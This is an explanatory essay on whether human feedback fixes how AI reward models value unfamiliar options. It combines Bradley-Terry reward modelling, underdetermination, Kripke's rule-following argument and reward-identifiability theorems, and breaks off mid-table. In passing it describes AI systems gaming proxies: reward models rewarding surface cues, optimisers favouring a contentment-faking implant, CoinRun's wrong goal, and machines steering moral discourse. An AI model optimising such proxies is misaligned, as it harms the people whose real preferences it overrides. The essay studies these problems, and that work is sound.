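# Whether Human Feedback Determines How an AI Should Value Unfamiliar Options

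## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which machines use examples of people's choices, preferred answers and demonstrated behaviour to infer what people want. Researchers use examples because nobody has managed to write human preferences down as rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compares the task to spotting cats in a video. Programmers could not write a rule for that either, so they built systems that learn from labelled pictures.

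Every such example concerns a situation that somebody has met or at least thought about. A machine that acts in the world will also have to rank options that nobody has ever judged. It will produce a ranking even then, because a function that scores options returns a score for any option it is given. What could make one of those rankings the right one, and would human feedback lead a machine to it?

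### How a machine learns a score from people

A *value model* is any learned function that ranks or scores options by how good people would judge them to be. A *reward model* is a value model that developers train on human judgments and whose scores they use to train or steer another AI system. The human input mostly takes one of two forms. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of what the developers want, either a person doing it or an answer to imitate. A *preference comparison* is a human judgment that one of two options is better than the other.

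Developers can use demonstrations for plain imitation, by training a system to produce what the expert produced. They can also use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a scoring function that would make the expert's behaviour sensible. If a driver slows down before every school, the program looks for a function under which slowing down near schools scores well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists four problems with this method: many scoring functions explain the same behaviour, good demonstrations are not always available, it is hard for the system to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

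Comparisons ask less of people. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and still know which of two answers is better. To get from such choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that each option has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

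$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own.

In training, the raters' choices are known and the scores are not, so the training algorithm uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Once the model scores the rater's choice far above the alternative, that pair has almost no further influence on the model.

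According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has been through *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text), replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The finished reward model scores the output of another system, and a second round of training adjusts that system's *policy* (the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation) to earn higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original policy. Zhao explains that they do this partly to keep the system's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

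### Where the data run out

That penalty exists because scores become less trustworthy *off-distribution*, meaning in situations unlike those in the training data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, training on unlimited data recovers the correct preference probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data, but this guarantee does not cover any other pair.

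They also measured how much a modest mismatch between training and test data lowers accuracy. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and tested them all on one of the four, a broad set of requests to chatbots called UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly, while models trained on two collections that concentrate on safety ordered 74% and 75% correctly. The "correct" labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people. All of this is ordinary chatbot text, which is only slightly off-distribution compared with an option that no human has ever encountered.

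*Underdetermination* is the condition in which several value functions fit all the data but differ elsewhere. In a medical example from Zhao, a rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits an important warning. The label records only that the first answer won, not how much its caution mattered or what the rater would think of two longer answers. A reward model can therefore learn to reward the wrong quality and still predict raters' choices very well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives polite tone and a high level of detail as examples. If most winning answers in a collection have these qualities, the model may reward them everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that learned surface cues of this kind. The cues did predict the chosen answer in the training data,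 so nothing in that data counted against them.

Machine learning researchers usually check a model by testing it on data held back from training. This does not help much here, because the held-back data comes from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equally good held-out results could behave very differently once in use, in areas from medical imaging to language processing.

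More data does not always resolve underdetermination. If two scoring functions produce the same preferences over everything people compare, no number of comparisons will distinguish them, as Skalse and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data of a given kind is called *partial identifiability*. Some of it is harmless. For example, comparisons cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every Bradley-Terry score, but the constant never changes which option scores highest.

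When several functions fit the data equally well, the learner still ends up with one of them. Whatever determines which one is its *inductive bias*. In his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated how much learning depends on this bias. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways of sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile". A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image.

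The count shows that data alone never determine how a model treats unfamiliar cases; the model's bias also matters. That bias need not be bad, since image classifiers do cope with new photographs. A reward model also retains what it learned in pretraining, including from a great deal of human writing about people who say they are fine when they are not.

### Contentment and reports of contentment

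In an example adapted from one by Soares, two value functions score options for a town of 100 people. The *contentment function* gives an option one point for every ten people who are content. The *report function* gives one point for every ten people who report being content.

| Option | People content | People reporting contentment |
|---|---|---|
| The town gets clean water | 80 | 80 |
| Nothing changes | 60 | 60 |
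| The main employer closes | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone gets an implant that makes them declare themselves content | 10 | 100 |

The functions give identical scores to the top three options, which are familiar. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both predict an 88% probability that people will prefer clean water to no change, and a 95% probability that they will prefer no change to the closure. If people choose at these rates, both functions predict correctly and incur exactly the same training penalty. Their penalties would remain equal after a million more comparisons from towns where people mean what they say.

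Then someone invents the implant. The chance that people prefer it to clean water is about one in 1,100 under the contentment function and 88% under the report function.

Real data are more varied than this, which helps. If the training set includes prisoners who praise the warden, and a human has judged them badly off, the report function makes a wrong prediction. But a slightly different function, "people report being content when they are free to speak", fits that case and still favours the implant if the implant also works in private. A new example rules out a rival function only if somebody thought of a case where it and the intended function give different answers. In Soares's version, a machine learns from happy and suffering humans, then builds animatronic figures that proclaim their happiness. He finds it entirely plausible that whoever assembled the data would forget to include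 an animatronic figure with a low rating, because the point is too obvious to occur to anyone.

### Why the worry concerns very capable systems

A wrong score for the implant does no harm while nobody can build one. This point is central to what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem, which is that the more outcomes an AI can bring about, the more outcomes it needs to value correctly. A system that picks the next song needs to value only songs correctly, but a system with superhuman abilities could produce things outside all human experience, where there are no precedents to extrapolate from.

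Such a system would also seek out these options, because an AI that searches for the highest score favours new options with extreme scores rather than sampling them at random. In the table, the report function gives the implant 10, the highest possible score, so a thorough search on that function ends at the implant or at something equally bad. Soares points out more generally that nearly everything in human experience that looks like a happy person is about two metres tall and matters morally. If the score only counts happy-looking things, a system can get more of them by making each one small and using few resources, which takes the search outside human experience. He also gives a small real example. In 2002, an evolutionary algorithm had the task of producing an oscillating circuit, and it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby machines,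 a possibility the experimenters had not considered.

Yudkowsky made the argument about values early, in *Magical Categories*, which criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to make human happiness, as those machines recognised it, the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard answered that no superintelligence would make so crude a mistake. But calling it a mistake presupposes the human concept of a smile. Yudkowsky replied that the training pictures fit a concept of "smile" that includes the molecular faces just as well as one that excludes them. The machine would adopt one or the other depending on how it performs induction, even though the correct choice depends on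 human preferences. According to Soares, Hibbard later accepted that his proposal had this flaw.

In January 2009 Yudkowsky followed with *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a future shaped by goals not inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that learned values would fail like this, since a machine-learned model of faces is usually slightly inaccurate but does not leave out nostrils.

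### Four separate questions

"Does human feedback determine the value of the implant?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether human dispositions fix any verdict on the new option. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how the person would judge it on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about. On that definition, the town's verdict on the implant exists before anyone asks for it. A sceptical argument about rules denies that finite dispositions can settle unseen cases at all, but there is a difficulty even without that argument. Yudkowsky argues that the case of Terri Schiavo, the American patient whose life support became a national controversy, raised considerations that had played no part in how anyone in Ancient Greece told the living from the dead. People had to argue about the case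 to reach a verdict, and they did not all reach the same one.

Even if there is a definite verdict, the examples in the data might not reveal it. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic that they can. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health, and people value health. Since most values serve other values in this way, he argues, a machine that models the connections can predict attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes. The argument works well for cases like the scorpion. It helps less with the implant, where the dispute is over which value is basic, because the inference requires already knowing that people care about reports for the sake of contentment.

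Which function is learned also depends on the learner. If the data support the contentment function and the report function equally, the learner's inductive bias may still favour the contentment function, which is the intended one. It may also favour the wrong function, as it did with the CoinRun agent, a game-playing program that learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to fetch a coin. Whether a learner selects the right function has to be tested by experiment, and the result can differ between learners.

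Finally, the model's score for the implant cannot be checked against a human judgment, because none exists. Testing on held-out familiar cases does not help, because both functions score perfectly on them. Taylor et al. (2016) propose training systems to notice when the data leave a new case badly underdetermined and to tell their operators. Soares wants the same, but warns that a machine that does not know which ambiguities matter might begin with questions about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and ask whether happy people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

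## Kripke's quus: do finite human dispositions settle unseen cases?

On de Font-Reaulx's definition of valuing, a person already has a verdict on the implant, just as a wine glass in a cupboard is already fragile, because both depend on what would happen rather than what has happened. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument against a very similar theory about the meaning of words. His main example was the plus sign, but little in the argument depends on arithmetic. If it succeeds, a person's past and her present dispositions may not determine what would count as correct in a case she has never met.

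The argument appears in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke's account of a problem he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke did not present the argument as his own view, and scholars disagree about whether it was Wittgenstein's, so philosophers often credit it to an imaginary author called Kripkenstein.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary; everyone has some limit.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic then tells her she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with arithmetic and agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His claim is that "plus", as Jones has used it up to now, never stood for addition. It stood for a function called *quus*:

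$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum Jones has ever done has the same answer under plus and quus. So the sceptic says that if she wants to keep using the word "plus" as she always has, the answer is 5.

Kripke calls the suggestion wild and assumes it is false. If it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the argument is a search for that fact. The sceptic lets Jones cite anything, including the private contents of her mind, and grants that she remembers all of it perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten candidates that Kripke considers.

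Her past sums can't settle which function she meant, since each one fits both. Jones may reply that she learned addition as a procedure, not as a list of answers. She learned to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except when someone has made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the result is 5. Jones can only explain "count" with more words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

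A mental image doesn't settle what Jones means by a word either. Suppose she pictures a green patch whenever she uses the word "green". The picture resembles a lime in colour and a blue tile in shape, so she still needs a rule for comparing things with it, and the sceptic can give that rule a strange reading too. She also can't settle her meaning by pointing to a computer program that adds. Seo and Thorson note in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that the code follows rules somebody has to understand, and that a real computer can have design faults or break down. To call one of its outputs a malfunction, Jones would have to appeal to what its designer meant it to compute.

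### No way of knowing, or nothing to know

Kripke's sceptic grants Jones all the evidence there could be about what she meant. If she still can't name anything that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that nothing does, and that there was never anything for her to remember. This goes further than the familiar kind of doubt, which assumes that Jones meant something definite and denies only that anyone can prove what it was.

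In value learning, a contentment function and a report function can fit the same data. If people really care about one of them, as one naturally assumes, better data might reveal which. But if Kripke's sceptic is right about a value word, even a complete scan of every brain in the town would not help, because nothing in those brains settles which function the word refers to.

An older puzzle, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, looks similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), an object is *grue* if it is green before some chosen time and blue thereafter. If the chosen time is the year 2100, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support two incompatible predictions about the emeralds of 2101. Goodman takes for granted that we know what "green" and "grue" mean and asks which pattern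 we should expect to continue. Kripke asks what made "green" mean green in the first place, a question that even a perfect theory of prediction could leave unanswered. In value learning, Goodman's puzzle applies to the machine, which must project some function from its data, and Kripke's applies to the people who supplied the data.

### The dispositional answer

The most popular reply is that Jones meant plus because of the answers she *would* have given. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but she was disposed to say 125.

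Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains the appeal of dispositionalism with an invented word. People use "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe. They then come across a shade that none of them has seen before. Their past use can't settle whether the new shade is karatakai, but they already had dispositions to apply the word to it or withhold it, and a dispositionalist says that these settle the question. De Font-Reaulx makes the same argument about outcomes instead of colours.

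One of Kripke's three objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there, so Jones may likewise have dispositions to give sums she would not live to compute. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not say that she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

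Jared Warren offered a better answer in 2020. At school Jones learned to add column by column. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12. If the numbers have a trillion digits she will never finish, but for each column she has a disposition to carry out that step. Warren calls these dispositions together a *composite disposition*, which seems to answer the complaint about length. His answer depends on Jones getting the small steps right, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren accepts that it works only if the next objection can be answered.

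People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. We would normally say that she means addition and does it badly. But if her answers determine what she means, she means a different function, for which 28 is correct, and she has never made a mistake. Warren proposes counting only the dispositions people have in normal conditions, when they are rested and free of mind-altering chemicals, and requiring that wrong answers become vanishingly rare as the number of questions grows. The encyclopedia's entry objects that Jones might reliably give sums under those conditions while meaning a quus-like function and consistently miscalculating it. To exclude this, the description of normal conditions would have to specify that she means addition.

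Guardo makes a related point, which he calls the Privilege Argument. Jones has dispositions to use a word when she is tired as well as when she is rested, so a dispositionalist must explain why the rested ones fix what she means. The dispositionalist can't answer that she uses the word correctly when rested, because correct use is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Kripke thought that almost all the problems reduced to his remaining objection, which is that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, while the meaning of her words concerns what she *should* say if she wants to be faithful to it. A fragile glass that fails to shatter has not made an error. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke remarked in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a conditional one.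 For values, the gap between "will" and "should" is clear even on the weakest reading of "should". If a version of the implant altered its wearers' judgement along with their speech, people would be disposed to approve of it once they had it, but hardly anyone would count that in its favour.

### What she would say with more time and memory

One could try to repair the dispositional account by idealising Jones's dispositions, saying that she meant plus because she would give the sum if she had enough time and memory and her attention never lapsed.

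Kripke considers two ways to spell out the "if" and objects to both. The first describes physical improvements, such as stuffing Jones's skull with extra brain matter and keeping her alive for a billion years. Nobody has any idea what she would say then. She might go mad, or start answering by a quus-like rule. The second gives Jones whatever she needs to carry out her intentions concerning large numbers. She will then certainly give the sum, provided that she intended to add. But the sceptic asked what makes it true that she intended to add, so this answer is circular.

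We face the same choice if we say that the right verdict on a strange new option is the one people would reach with full information and plenty of time to think. If we describe that process neutrally, as a thousand years of thinking with perfect recall, it might end almost anywhere, and it is hard to see why the people of the town should feel bound by the result. If we describe it as thinking *well*, without confusion or corruption, we need a standard for good thinking. That standard is itself a value, and nobody knows how it would apply to a mind a thousand years old.

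Some idealisations are still useful. If a resident opposes the clean water scheme because she misread the price, it is reasonable to treat what she would say after rereading it as her view, because the correction is small and many facts about her as she is now support the prediction. Kripke's point becomes stronger as the imagined judge differs more from the real one, and people imagine a very different judge when the options are very unfamiliar.

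### Other replies to the sceptic

David Lewis thought the naive answer to the quus puzzle was correct. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. In 1983 he supported this with a theory that some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them really are alike. On this theory, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use, and quadding, he wrote, "is worse by a disjunction". Green is a better candidate than grue for the same reason. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that a speaker knows what she means without first working out which function is most natural, and that the theory gives her very little control over what she means.

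Even if Lewis is right, his appeal to naturalness rules out quus only because quus has an arbitrary switch at 57. The report function from the town has no such switch, so naturalness doesn't rule it out, though it is the more dangerous rival. Reporting contentment is an ordinary property, probably easier to define than contentment, and the two diverge only because somebody has built a new device.

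Some philosophers, including Boghossian and Colin McGinn, think Kripke should have taken more seriously the idea that meaning is basic. On this view, there is a fact that Jones means plus, and it doesn't consist in any other fact about her behaviour, brain or feelings. Kripke called this move "desperate" and found it mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could already contain the answers to infinitely many sums. John McDowell replies that the mystery comes from assuming that a person must *interpret* whatever is in her mind before she can act on it. He may well be right, and many philosophers prefer some view of this kind to the sceptic's, but it doesn't much help someone training a machine. Jones may know directly what she means, but the machine has only her recorded choices, which fit plus and quus equally well.

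Kripke offers a solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. He concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded and asks instead when people are entitled to *say* that Jones means plus. His answer is that they are entitled to say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough. If a customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, each has enough grounds to say that the other means five by "five". A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth has nobody to correct him, so there is no difference between what is right and what seems right to him.

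Blackburn objected that a community, like an individual, will only ever do finitely many sums, and its agreement on those fits some version of quus as well as it fits plus. Whatever seems right to the whole community is also right by its own lights, just as it is for a lone speaker. Wright (1984) likewise held that the community ultimately does no better than the lone speaker when it comes to objective meaning. A defender of Kripke can answer that his solution was never meant to supply the missing fact, only to describe a practice of agreement and correction that works without it. That seems fair, but such a practice covers only cases where people have had occasion to correct one another.

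Guardo, who had criticized Warren's theory, adopted his own version of dispositionalism in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoids Kripke's challenge by giving up standards of correctness and revising the notion of meaning so that it no longer needs them. For the implant, the equivalent position would be that people will react to it in various ways and that none of these reactions is correct. This position is consistent, but it implies that there is no right verdict for a developer to find.

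### From "plus" to "harm" and "consent"

A case can be new and still have a settled answer. Seo and Thorson borrow an example from the playwright Jean Kerr, who told her sons before a dinner party not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the steps. The boys ate the daisies off the dining table. No rule covered this and Kerr had never thought about it, yet they had clearly done something she didn't want.

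In a harder case, a woman agrees, freely and with full information, to let a hospital copy her mind into a computer and put the copy through a long and painful experiment. The copy wakes up remembering that it agreed. Has it consented? Until now, nobody has had a memory of consenting that came from someone else's consent, so everything people have ever said about consent fits both a rule under which the copy has consented and one under which only the woman has.

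So far, "consent" is like "plus" in that neither past use nor an explanation of the word settles the new case. If someone explains consent as free and informed agreement by the person affected, people can still disagree about who "the person affected" is, just as they could disagree about what "count" means when it was used to explain "plus". Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue the same for "do not harm". New technology keeps producing forms of harm that did not exist when people adopted the rule, and in their view only values outside the rule can determine how it applies.

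But addition has an agreed method for working out new cases. Two strangers who add the same pair of 40-digit numbers will either get the same answer or be able to find the column where one of them slipped. Warren's composite dispositions rely on this, since they are built from small steps that everybody can already do. There is no such method for applying "consent" to new cases. Lawyers and ethicists often reach agreement by arguing from precedent, but two careful people who start from the same precedents may still reach different conclusions.

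Kripke's complaint about finitude also applies differently here. Jones has no disposition at all regarding trillion-digit sums, whereas almost anyone who hears about the copied woman will have some reaction, and may have several. A listener might say that the copy consented if she first hears how carefully the woman read the forms, and say the opposite if she first hears the copy begging for the experiment to stop, even though she is sober and rested both times. Guardo's question about privilege is then which answer reveals what she means by "consent." That is harder to settle here than in arithmetic, where everyone at least agrees which of Smith's answers are mistakes.

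The sceptic also looks less eccentric here, because nobody believes the quus hypothesis, but sensible people could disagree about the copy. If they did, Kripke's appeal to the community would not answer the sceptic. Seo and Thorson use the examples of abortion, capital punishment and wearing face masks during an epidemic to show that there may be no agreed community to judge who is applying an ethical rule properly.

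The general sceptical argument gives no special reason to worry about values. If it shows that no fact settles whether the implant is harmful, it also shows that no fact settles 68 + 57, and people still trust their sums. Where people's reactions to a new case agree, regardless of how the question is worded or who is asked, the case has as good an answer as an addition problem does. The daisies and de Font-Reaulx's scorpion in the bedroom pass that test. The implant probably passes too, at least for people who understand what it does. The copied woman may not, and quite possibly her case has no answer yet.

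The philosopher George Wilson has proposed that what people mean by an expression is settled only over time. This is hard to believe of addition, since 125 seems to have been the right answer to 68 + 57 before anyone did the sum, but it is close to a description of how courts treat the word "consent". Badea and Artus give the example of the flying wedge, a tactic from early American football in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. It was very effective and broke no rule, but it was also dangerous and dull. The sport's rule-makers outlawed it, although no rule had ever mentioned skill or flair. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued those qualities until the wedge threatened them.

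The ban on the wedge may have revealed what people already valued, in which case a good enough model of football's followers could have predicted the verdict from those values before anyone invented the wedge. But if the ban decided a question that was still open, a model could at most have forecast what people would decide, and a machine that acted on its forecast would have made the decision before the people entitled to make it.

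### What writers on AI have made of it

Badea and Artus call it the *Interpretation Problem* that a machine can satisfy any instruction in ways its makers would reject. Under their Law of Interpretative Exposure, the danger grows with the machine's causal connection to the world. A Go program can surprise its makers harmlessly because it can only place stones. Since adding rules won't solve the problem, they propose that machines learn to interpret rules in light of the values behind them, partly from examples, until they develop something like a virtuous character. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer Kripke's argument, which begins with a learner who has already seen plenty of correct examples.

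*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's problem most directly to current systems. Barman, Naim and Asher argue that a language model's training text is a finite history of use like Jones's, so success on any finite test leaves open which rule the model has learned. They trained several small models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. One of them, Lucie-7B, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and got 98.6% of sums right in that range, but only 13.6% with one or two extra digits and 2.3% with three or four.

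A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, practised on numbers of up to 20 digits and got nothing right on longer ones. When Barman and colleagues added position markers showing which digits line up in a column, it got 73% right with one or two extra digits and 34% with three or four. The markers only bias the model towards one way of extending its examples and don't tell it how to carry. The researchers credit most of the improvement to that bias.

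Giving models the rule was not enough either. In another test, larger models received a complete step-by-step procedure for addition and had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right but showed correct working for only 24 of those 90, and its score fell to 39% for 35-digit numbers. The experiments also showed that two models can perform similarly on an ordinary test but differ elsewhere. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of 214 school word problems directly, but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write a general formula from one problem and apply it to a matching problem with new numbers.

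These results bear on Kripke's argument less directly than the framing suggests. The sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly up to a million digits, because it might still diverge at a million and one. And a model that garbles a 33-digit sum is not following quus or any other tidy rule. The experiments test the learner, and they show that these particular models, without help, do not carry on from examples the way people do. The models were small or medium-sized open ones working without a calculator, and Barman and colleagues accept that tools or stronger biases might extend the range. Researchers can mark the 33-digit answers only because addition has an agreed method, and nobody could mark a model's verdict on the copied woman in the same way.

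They also observe that, on Kripke's solution, other people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct them, whereas a model under test faces a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about a fixed set of cases. This observation does carry over to values, because the comparisons that train a reward model are a fixed record too. If a community settles the meaning of "consent" by arguing about new cases, a record completed before those arguments can't contain their results.

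Seo and Thorson reached a similar conclusion about earlier language models such as GPT-3, which learned from text without taking part in any community that could query and correct them. They then considered a remedy, an AI that joins the moral conversation and accepts correction as people do. But such systems would think much faster than people and be easy to copy, so they might soon supply most of the participants and arguments. The shared understanding of words like "harm" could then drift towards whatever suited the machines. If a community's agreement determines how a word correctly applies to new cases, the machines' usage would then count as correct, even though the community's human members might have had little influence on it.

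## The reward-identification theorems: what unlimited data leave open

Suppose that Kripke's sceptic is wrong, and people do have a definite value for every outcome, including outcomes they have never thought about. A machine still has to work out those values from what people do and choose. Several groups of researchers have shown mathematically that even unlimited data often fail to settle the values, even if the machine already knows the formula by which people's values produce their choices. The most systematic treatment is *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which sorts the common kinds of data by what each leaves undetermined about people's values.

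### Grouping reward functions by the data they produce

The theory describes the world as a set of *states*. In each state an agent picks an *action*, which leads to another state. The state, the action and the next state together form a *transition*. A *reward function* assigns a number to every transition, and the agent tries to get a high total, in which later rewards usually count for less.

Suppose a woman lives on a river bank. Every morning she either stays at home or rows across. When she rows, the strong current carries her to the north landing or the south landing with equal probability. Her reward function assigns one number to staying at home and one to reaching each landing. An observer wants to work out these three numbers.

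Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns data, such as a record of how often the woman rows. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two reward functions belong to the same group, and even unlimited data from that source can't separate them. Which member of the group a learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias.

This may not matter. Let $g$ be whatever somebody wants to compute from the learned reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

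$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if every function in the group gives the same answer in use. The contentment function and the report function belong to one group as long as all the data come from ordinary towns. That is harmless for a decision about clean water, but not for one about the implant.

### What each kind of data leaves open

If the woman never makes a mistake, and crossing is better on average than staying, she will row every morning. Her record shows that crossing is better, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 1,000. More generally, optimal behaviour reveals the best actions in the states the agent visits. The rewards in states it never visits can be almost anything, provided they are not so high that staying away would have been a mistake.

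Mistakes make behaviour more informative. The usual model of a fallible person, called *Boltzmann-rational*, assumes that people err more often when less is at stake. For two actions it gives the same probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, so if staying is worth 0 and crossing is worth 1 on average, the woman rows on 73% of mornings. The observer can infer the size of the difference in value from how often she errs. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the observer can infer only differences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the economists' version of the problem has the same limit.

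Noisy behaviour leaves two kinds of ambiguity about reward. *Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the ranking of plans. *Redistribution* changes the rewards of the states an action might lead to while keeping their average the same. The woman's decisions depend on the average over both landings, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she prefers one of them.

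A preference comparison can show whether the woman prefers a trip that ended at the north landing or one that ended at the south landing. In this theory, people compare *trajectories*, which are complete histories from a starting state onwards, or *fragments* of them. Fragments are more informative because she can compare a single step with nothing happening, which has a total reward of zero. If she prefers the step with probability $p$, its reward is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1 when $p$ is 73%.

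| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | How much better the best actions are, how the others rank, most rewards in unvisited places | Yes |
| Noisy behaviour | When rewards arrive, how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | To some extent, when rewards arrive; transitions that no trajectory reaches | Yes |
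| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions, often the sizes of rewards | Not always |

The last row shows that, surprisingly, people who never err are worse teachers, because their choices reveal only the order in which they rank outcomes. Suppose someone ranks three outcomes whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 4. An even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 2.5, which beats a certain 2. If the best outcome were worth 2.5 instead of 4, the ranking would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 1.75, less than the certain 2.

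The advantage of noisy comparisons therefore depends on the learner having the right formula for the noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons no longer determine the scores if some answers have more variable scores than others and the learner has to estimate that variability too. This is because doubling every score and every spread leaves the choices the same. The paper proposes asking how likely each answer is to clear each of two fixed standards of quality. This determines the score and the spread, but only for the kinds of prompt and answer that occur in the data.

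Noisy comparisons of fragments, the best source in the table, have a similar limit. They don't determine the reward for impossible transitions, which the theory defines as those with zero probability in the environment that the data come from. Suppose no rowing boat can reach an island below a waterfall. A reward function that assigns the island a million fits all the comparisons exactly as well as one that assigns it zero. Similarly, the townspeople's comparisons can't determine the implant's value until somebody invents it.

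### When familiar states become reachable in a new way

Data about two landings unsurprisingly carry no information about an island. Skalse and colleagues also prove a less obvious result, Theorem 4.2, for the case where the machine later meets only familiar states.

The observer knows from the woman's noisy behaviour that rowing is worth 1 on average. Now someone builds a motorboat that always reaches the north landing, and a machine has to decide whether to take her across in it.

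| The woman's tastes | North | South | Rowing (even chance of each) | Motorboat (always north) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes both equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She loves north and hates south | 101 | −99 | 1 | 101 |
| She hates north and loves south | −99 | 101 | 1 | −99 |

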